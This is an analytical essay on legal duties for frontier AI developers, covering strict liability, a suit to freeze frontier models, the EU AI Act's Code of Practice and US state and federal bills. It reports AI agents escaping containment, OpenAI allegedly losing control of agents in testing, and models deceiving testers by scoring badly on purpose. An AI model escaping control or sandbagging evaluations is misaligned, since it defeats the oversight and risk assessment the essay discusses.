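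The Institute's later test, which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, is simpler. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. More than a billion people use AI, but only about a dozen companies train frontier models. Whether AI is in common use depends on whether a court treats the activity as using the models or training them. Training is more like blasting, which few people do although many use the buildings and roads it makes possible.

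Shavell (2024) would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. Shavell argues that the requirement exempts hunting, construction and gas transmission however dangerous they are, and that it has little basis in earlier law, since the first *Restatement* appears to have invented it. Without the requirement, widespread use of a developer's AI would not exempt the developer from strict liability.

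### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of frontier models as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers liable for the resulting harm even if they took reasonable care. He says such care cannot yet remove the risk, and developers who don't pay for the remaining harm have too little reason to reduce it.

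Strict liability would change the developer's incentives in the invented example even though no further safeguard exists. The developer would bear the remaining $50 million of expected loss, so it would gain from researching a better safeguard or building a less dangerous system, and it would drop a project worth less to it than $50 million. A court would not have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, a question developers can answer far better than judges.

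Strict liability puts a price on the residual risk but, unlike an adequate-safety duty, sets no limit on it. A developer that expected to earn $2 billion would accept the $50 million and proceed, with the chance of disaster still at 1 in 2,000. Strict liability could also stop some systems that do more good than harm, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefits to society.

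A bigger problem is that a company can't lose more than it owns. If the developer in the example has $20 billion, a $100 billion judgment would bankrupt it but cost it only $20 billion. Its expected liability is then $10 million, not $50 million, so it would refuse to pay $30 million for a new safeguard that removed the remaining risk. With a larger possible disaster, the developer would have to consider an even smaller share of the harm.

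Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, and Weil recommends it. An insurer would charge more for dangerous systems and might demand better safeguards before covering them. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its filing that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also says its present insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance could still make developers careful about accidents that cost a few billion dollars.

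For disasters too large to compensate, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a lesser accident. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but no court could ever collect the damages. Adding $100 billion to the damages for the lesser accident would raise the developer's expected liability by the same $1 billion.

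This is ingenious, but courts would struggle to do it. They would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened, which risk models can't yet do. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If the lesser accident did $1 billion of harm, the $100 billion award in the example would be a hundred times that, and an award that large brings back the problem of insolvency.

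Victims must also prove what caused their loss. A criminal who attacks a hospital's computers may use several AI models along with ordinary hacking tools, and investigators may never find out which contributed to the harm. A developer can also argue that the criminal's choice, not the model, caused the harm. The new European Directive lets a court presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the link is likely, but American victims generally have to prove it.

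To win a negligence claim, the victims must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the accident. In the invented example, the $10 million safeguard would have prevented half of all accidents, so if a developer skipped it and the disaster happened, the chance that it would have prevented the disaster is exactly 50%. American courts normally require more than 50%, so the victims might lose even against a developer that had plainly broken its duty. Strict liability removes this difficulty because the victims only have to show that the system caused the harm.

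### The suit to stop frontier development

Compensation is little use to people killed in a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court in San Francisco to act before a catastrophe happens. They want an order banning the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on that date, and from letting AI systems do research on their own to create more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

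The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs name five practices they consider unlawful, including deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the allegation that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

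California courts deciding whether something is a public nuisance weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs therefore do not have to identify a safeguard that the companies should have used. Their complaint alleges that there is "no reliable method to control" the systems and quotes the companies' own executives on the danger.

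This comes close to an adequate-safety duty, but the plaintiffs want an order that limits capability rather than risk. The order would prohibit a more capable model even if someone found a way to make it safe, and would leave the present models in use.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks the plaintiffs will have difficulty winning this order. Showing that AI is dangerous does not prove that a judge may suspend a whole field of technology. Hetzscholdt also argues that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Engineers can't predict everything an aircraft will do, for example, but they can keep its risks within bounds. No court had ruled on the suit by 13 November.

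California's own suit against OpenAI makes a more conventional argument under the same law and nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If California wins, OpenAI could comply by improving its containment and monitoring, and then continue its work. The nonprofits cite the same attack as evidence that no such improvement would be enough.

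## State of the art and acceptable risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines the two kinds of duty. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Article 9 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing.

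The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who wrote the detailed rules for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, so Article 55 is in effect the Act's rule for frontier developers.

### The duties in Article 55

| Duty | Standard in the text |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" |
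| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | None |
| Record and report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack | "An adequate level" of protection |

Article 55 mentions the state of the art only in the duty to evaluate models. A developer must use up-to-date methods to find out how dangerous its model is, but the article doesn't specify how far it must reduce the danger. Suppose the tests reveal a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and the developer's safeguards halve it. The developer has mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but whether it has done enough depends on how the Commission, and eventually the courts, interpret the article in light of the Act's general aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

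The cybersecurity duty looks more like an adequate-safety duty, because a developer would breach it if even its best defences were inadequate. But Article 55, like American nuclear law, contains no measure of adequacy.

Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European standard replaces the code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail that the article omits.

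### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. Its glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, which may require best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either.

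In case 3, the weak common package would be best practice if the industry accepted it as its best, but it would not be the state of the art.

Whether a method is "appropriate" depends on what it achieves. A developer can use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, but otherwise, according to the Code's recitals, it will often need at least the state of the art. If the state of the art fails to achieve the purpose, the developer needs a better method, even if none exists yet.

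The Code mostly uses these words where Article 55 does. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate a model, bring out its full abilities in tests, work out how it could cause harm, estimate the risk and check whether safeguards work. The safeguards themselves only have to be appropriate for making the risk acceptable. So the Code requires best practice mainly in how developers measure risk, and adequate safety in how they respond to it.

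### An invented model under Measures 4.1 and 4.2

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the chapter contain the rules on acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, a developer sorts models into risk tiers. It must define the tiers by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. It may also use risk estimates to define them.

Suppose a developer sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A model is in tier 1 if it can break into a simulated small company's network, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts. It is in tier 2 if it can do the same to a well-defended network like a power company's, and in tier 3 if it can break into several such networks at once. The developer decides that the risk from a tier 1 model is acceptable if safeguards block 90% of testers' attempts to misuse it. For tier 2, they must block 99%. The developer has no safeguards it would trust for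 tier 3.

The new model breaks into the well-defended network in 14% of attempts. That would put it in tier 1, but the developer must add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. With earlier models, outside researchers eventually reached success rates 50% higher than the developer's own. Raising 14% by half gives 21%, so the developer treats the model as tier 2. The developer's best safeguards block only 95% of attempts at misuse, which lets through five times as many as its criteria allow, so it must conclude that the risk is not acceptable.

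Under Measure 4.2, a developer may then proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The invented developer might offer the model only to 40 security companies whose staff it has checked. It could go ahead with this limited release if a new assessment found the risk acceptable. If no form of release met the criteria, the developer would have to delay release.

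The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must find each of these risks acceptable, along with any others it has identified and the overall risk.

The rule also applies before release. "Use" includes the developer's own use, so a company that kept an unacceptable model for its own researchers would not comply. It is less clear how far the rule stops development, since a developer may have to train the model further to make it safer.

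This is an adequate-safety duty in almost exactly the form R ≤ T. It requires developers to stop when no available package brings the risk under the limit, but the Code does not set a value for T.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The developer chose every number in that example. If it had required safeguards to block 95% of attempts instead of 99%, the same model and safeguards would have passed. It could also have set the threshold for tier 2 at 30%, or chosen a smaller safety margin.

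The developer must justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must give the office its full framework, which has to explain how the tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. By the time it releases a model, it must normally also submit a report that gives a detailed justification for going ahead, the size of the safety margins, and the conditions under which the justification would fail. Independent evaluators must usually test the model too. A developer that loosens its criteria must record how and why in a changelog, which makes it harder to move the limit quietly after a bad result.

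The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, and it has published no acceptable level of risk to check a developer's judgment against. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" counts as an estimate. Markus Anderljung, one of the Code's vice-chairs, had co-written a recommendation that risk limits should help to set capability thresholds. The Code permits developers to use risk estimates in this way but doesn't require it. A developer can therefore meet the formal requirements with risk tiers that aren't based on any numerical risk limit.

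Critics also doubt that the AI Office can check what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

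There is a reasonable case for letting developers set the first criteria for acceptable risk. They know their models better than officials do, and a numerical limit that nobody can test would add little. A regulator could also learn from a dozen sets of criteria before choosing its own. But this works only if the regulator eventually sets its own criteria, or at least rejects those that are too lax. Until then, the company that profits from a release also decides how much risk the public should bear.

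### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with an older one that qualifies as a "safe reference model". The developer must have already put the older model through the full process and found its risks acceptable, or the model must have been on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

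The new model is "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk if three conditions hold. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model scores no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and nothing else known about the new model suggests a material increase in risk. The developer then doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to study it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The developer must still assess the risks and find them acceptable.

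This exemption is sensible for a slightly cheaper version of a well-tested model, since repeating every test would take time and probably reveal little. It also doesn't cover a new model that is clearly more capable than the developer's last, which is when a shortfall is most likely to appear.

The weak point is that a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without having passed the Code's acceptance test. The drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, and each could in principle serve as a reference for its own developer. Nobody had to show that these models' risks were acceptable, only that there was no good reason to think they were not. This reverses the burden of proof the Code otherwise places on the developer.

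Small increases could also add up, because a model that is slightly more capable than its reference can, if it passes the process, become the reference for the next one. The condition about material increases in risk should stop a long series of such steps, but only if somebody compares the latest model with the original. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped, which is a long time in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

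The security commitment has a different exemption. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### How to tell what the state of the art is

The Code's definition of the state of the art gives little help to developers who must identify and meet it. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains which measures qualify, who settles competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect.

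Their answer is that the wider community of experts should decide, including academics and civil society, rather than the providers alone. They propose three tests for a measure:

- **Availability:** providers can technically adopt it.
- **Proportionality:** its effectiveness justifies the burden, with more demanding measures where the risk is high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability:** independent experts can check that it works.

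Suppose a university group publishes a monitor that catches 99% of attempted cyberattacks by a small model. The monitor would count as available if developers could run it on a frontier model. If it doubled the cost of running the model, the AI Office would have to weigh the added cost against the attacks prevented. Other researchers would have to reproduce the 99% figure. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by The Future Society, which helped write the memo, describes a process in which the AI Office would assess the evidence with help from its scientific panel. The Office could then announce the new state of the art and list it in a register, with restricted access to sensitive details.

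Under the memo's proposal, an outsider could raise the standard without any company's consent, so the companies would gain less by holding back. A register could also be updated much faster than the EU's eight-year review cycle for industrial pollution allows.

Proportionality will probably cause the most argument. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) notes that regulators have no settled method for deciding when they can justifiably require a developer to evaluate its model. Weighing the cost of a safeguard against a catastrophe of unknown probability is even harder.

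### When the state of the art is not enough

The Future Society explains that, under the availability test, a measure must be technically feasible and "not purely aspirational" to count as state of the art. A developer that uses the best feasible safeguards therefore fully meets that standard however much risk remains, even in case 2, where the best known measures leave ten times too much. In this respect the EU's term is weaker than Germany's "state of science and technology", which can require precautions that don't yet exist.

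The same applies to measurement. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately scoring badly. If the best technique still misses some deception, the developer has met the evaluation duty but doesn't know what its model can do. It must then account for that uncertainty in its safety margin, which the Code requires to be appropriate. A wide margin might rule out every highly capable model, while a narrow one would leave most of the uncertainty unaddressed.

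Only the acceptance rule can then stop the model. The duty to use "appropriate" safeguards can require more than the state of the art, but it adds no separate ground for stopping the model, because safeguards are appropriate only if they make the risk acceptable under the developer's own criteria.

The legal force of the acceptance rule is uncertain. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. If that is right, the rule against proceeding is either already implicit in the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks or only a promise by signatories. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that it may release a model once it has done everything feasible to reduce the risk. A signatory would find this harder to argue, because the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. However, following the Code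 does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

The Commission doesn't depend entirely on the Code, however. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate, even if no better safeguard exists. It could therefore use this power in case 2, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. It would then have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

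### Article 9 and "as far as possible"

For high-risk systems, the Act itself requires that risk be acceptable. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce residual risk to a level judged acceptable and to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, considered the requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable, because a provider can always add another measure and the proposal set no point at which it could stop. The phrase came from EU law on medical devices, which defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and risks, but the AI proposal left out that definition.

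The history of medical device regulation suggests what might have followed. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard in which the phrase meant much the same as Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable", and a later clarification excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that manufacturers no longer knew how far they had to reduce risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put cost analysis in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Since "state of the art" in that field meant something close to current good practice, a duty that was stricter on paper had largely become a duty to follow best practice.

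Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to do the same. They found the Commission's definition of the state of the art close to circular, because it was unclear whether technical standards had to reflect the state of the art or would define it. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, in which providers would reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They thought openly weighing costs and benefits would be more trustworthy than pretending to ignore them.

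The final Article 9 adopted only part of this. It replaced "possible" with "technically feasible", but the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", without the word "reasonably". "Feasible" does not refer to cost, as American courts found when they interpreted the same word in the law on cotton dust. Cost can still be considered under other paragraphs. Providers should seek an appropriate balance when they apply the requirements together, and Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

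That last limit creates a difficulty in case 2. If the best feasible design leaves too much risk, the provider can't judge the risk acceptable and should not sell the system. But a provider might argue that Article 9 doesn't cover risks nobody can reasonably mitigate, so the test would not cover the worst shortfalls. A court would probably resist this reading, because it would defeat the article's purpose and because a provider can nearly always reduce a risk somewhat by warning users.

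Under Article 9, providers also judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk. It warns of "risk hacking", in which companies choose methods or adjust measurable features so that their systems seem less risky and qualify for lighter rules. The paper is mainly concerned with how companies classify systems, but a company that can choose its method has the same temptation when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

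Nobody has tested these rules in practice yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 55.

### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code when the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had announced that it would not sign. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed.

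The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an alert from the law firm WSGR. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and to use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

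It used them quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

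*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

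Staffing may limit how far the AI Office can go, because challenging a developer's claim that its risk is acceptable takes more expertise than checking that it has filed a report. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

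The cases may also depend on whether the Act applies to models under test. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an accidental escape doesn't closely resemble one. The Commission can counter with Article 55, which explicitly covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, a signatory's commitment not to develop or use a model with unacceptable risk would be largely voluntary until the model reached the market.

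## What United States frontier AI laws and bills require

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish a framework, but they don't forbid releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. The EU's Code of Practice does forbid this for companies that sign it. Lawmakers in California and New York had passed stronger bills, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor had the other rewritten.

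| State law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Central requirement | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Take "reasonable care"; release no model that poses an "unreasonable risk" | Reasonable care |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish a framework and follow it | Disclosure |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Replaced by the amended law | Deploy no model that would create an "unreasonable risk" | Reasonable care, or a limit without a number |
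| RAISE Act as amended | In force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | Disclosure |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor | Disclosure with an outside check |

### California

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance", but the bill's sponsors changed the wording in August 2024 after the industry objected. This shifted the standard from the safety of the model to the conduct of the developer, as in negligence law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. State bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie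 Endowment, 2025).

Newsom signed the replacement, *SB 53*, exactly a year after the veto. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and has revenue above $500 million a year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews whether they are adequate before deployment. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards and decides what counts as adequate.

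The framework must also describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer only has to describe its approach, not follow best practice. A developer that explained why it had adopted some of the industry's best practices and not others would probably comply. Even if developers had to follow these practices, the requirement would be weak, because a practice counts only if the industry agrees on it. The better but more expensive package in case 3 would not qualify because few developers use it.

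Developers must by law keep the promises in their frameworks, including voluntary ones, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer decides whether to promise best practice or adequate safety. Because a promise of adequate safety is easier to break, a cautious lawyer would advise promising best practice or making a vaguer promise than either.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to release a model only if its safeguards block 99% of misuse attempts, and its best safeguards for a new model block 95%. The developer can wait for better safeguards. It can release the model anyway and risk a fine, which for one violation would be at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Or it can change the 99% to 95%, publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and release the model lawfully.

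SB 53 does not forbid an unsafe deployment that follows the developer's framework. Its closest provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This would apply to a developer that called a model safe while knowing it was not, but not to one that acknowledged the danger and deployed the model anyway.

### New York

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical ..." (quoted in the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

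How strict this ban was would have depended on how courts read "unreasonable". A court could have treated the word as setting a ceiling on risk, or it could have weighed the danger against the model's usefulness, as courts can in negligence cases. On either reading, the developer in case 2 could not have won simply by proving that it used the best available safeguards, because the ban applied to the decision to deploy and the court would have looked at the risk that remained. But New York would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Because the evidence on catastrophic AI risks is so poor, the state might have been able to enforce the ban only against the most obviously dangerous models.

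Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she and the legislature reached a stalemate before legislative leaders won some concessions, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to largely match California's law. According to Cooley, the amendments removed the ban and the requirement to hire an independent auditor every year. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

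New York's final law closely resembles California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that it gives a new state office the power to make rules. The office could probably demand more detailed disclosure, but it would have weaker legal authority to restore a ban that the legislature had just deleted.

### What the Illinois auditor judges

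Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement like the one New York dropped. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes the auditor's task as determining whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act.

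The Illinois audits assess whether a developer followed its own framework, not the level of risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", and an auditor will have to look at both to find out whether a developer did what it promised. But if the framework accepts safeguards that block 95% of attempts at misuse, and the safeguards do block 95%, the developer should pass, even if the remaining 5% is enough to cause a disaster.

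The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law, under which a company must disclose its finances accurately but may still be a bad investment. Illinois checks the disclosure and leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad.

The audit is still an improvement on California's version. An outside expert in frontier AI safety will check whether the monitoring described in a developer's framework exists. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report. The clearest duty to follow best practice falls on the auditor, who must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike financial auditors, AI safety auditors have barely started to develop such standards.

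The White House may get external safety auditors into frontier AI companies sooner. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### A size of harm without a probability

American lawmakers have specified how large a disaster must be much more precisely than how likely it must be. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. For likelihood, SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the original RAISE Act to an "unreasonable" one.

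The British disaster limit for industrial sites also concerns an accident that kills 50 people, but HSE set a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The states have defined the harm without setting a maximum frequency (T in the formal model), so nobody can say whether a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI model causing such an incident is too high.

Anthropic used similar thresholds in a draft bill it circulated in Congress in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that could cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

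The requirement that a danger be "imminent" is hard to meet. A model with the risk in case 2, 1 in 1,000 a year, would probably cause no disaster for centuries, so a court might well decide that its danger was not imminent, even though the risk was ten times the limit. The test also treats a threat to 51 people the same as a threat to everyone. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

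### Three federal bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three more serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among its defined terms. This may not be an adequate-safety standard, though it sounds like one, because an acceptable level of mitigation may still leave too much risk. For example, the developer in case 2 removes 90% of the danger and is still ten times over the limit.

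Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would have displaced so many state laws. The version that Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July was narrower. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that this version let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment, and still overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte, to leave stronger state laws in place. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards.

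Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

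| Proposal | Who decides | Test | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce regulator, with independent testers | Whether the model is dangerous | Release probably goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, with independent testers | Approval before release | Release waits, at least for a time |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary, with government testers | Government safety standards; unacceptable danger | Depends on the standards |
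| Anthropic's October draft | The government, with independent testers | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster above a set size | Release goes ahead |

The last column is an inference from how each proposal works, and it matters more than the wording of the tests. A regulator that can only block a model has to justify doing so, probably in court, and inconclusive evidence would give it little support. Under a licensing system, the developer needs the regulator's approval. But licensing shifts the burden of proof only if the law is written that way. If the MONITOR Act's regulator had to approve every model that it could not show to be dangerous, the developer would still get the benefit of the doubt, after a delay.

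The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an adequate-safety duty, because a model can be unacceptably dangerous no matter which safeguards are available. How close it comes depends on standards that have not been written. Officials could require developers to keep risk below a stated level, or they could list the safeguards that good companies already use, which would create a best-practice duty.

One of the sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, says that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This puts the burden on the developer to show effort rather than safety, and a diligent company can still have an unsafe model.

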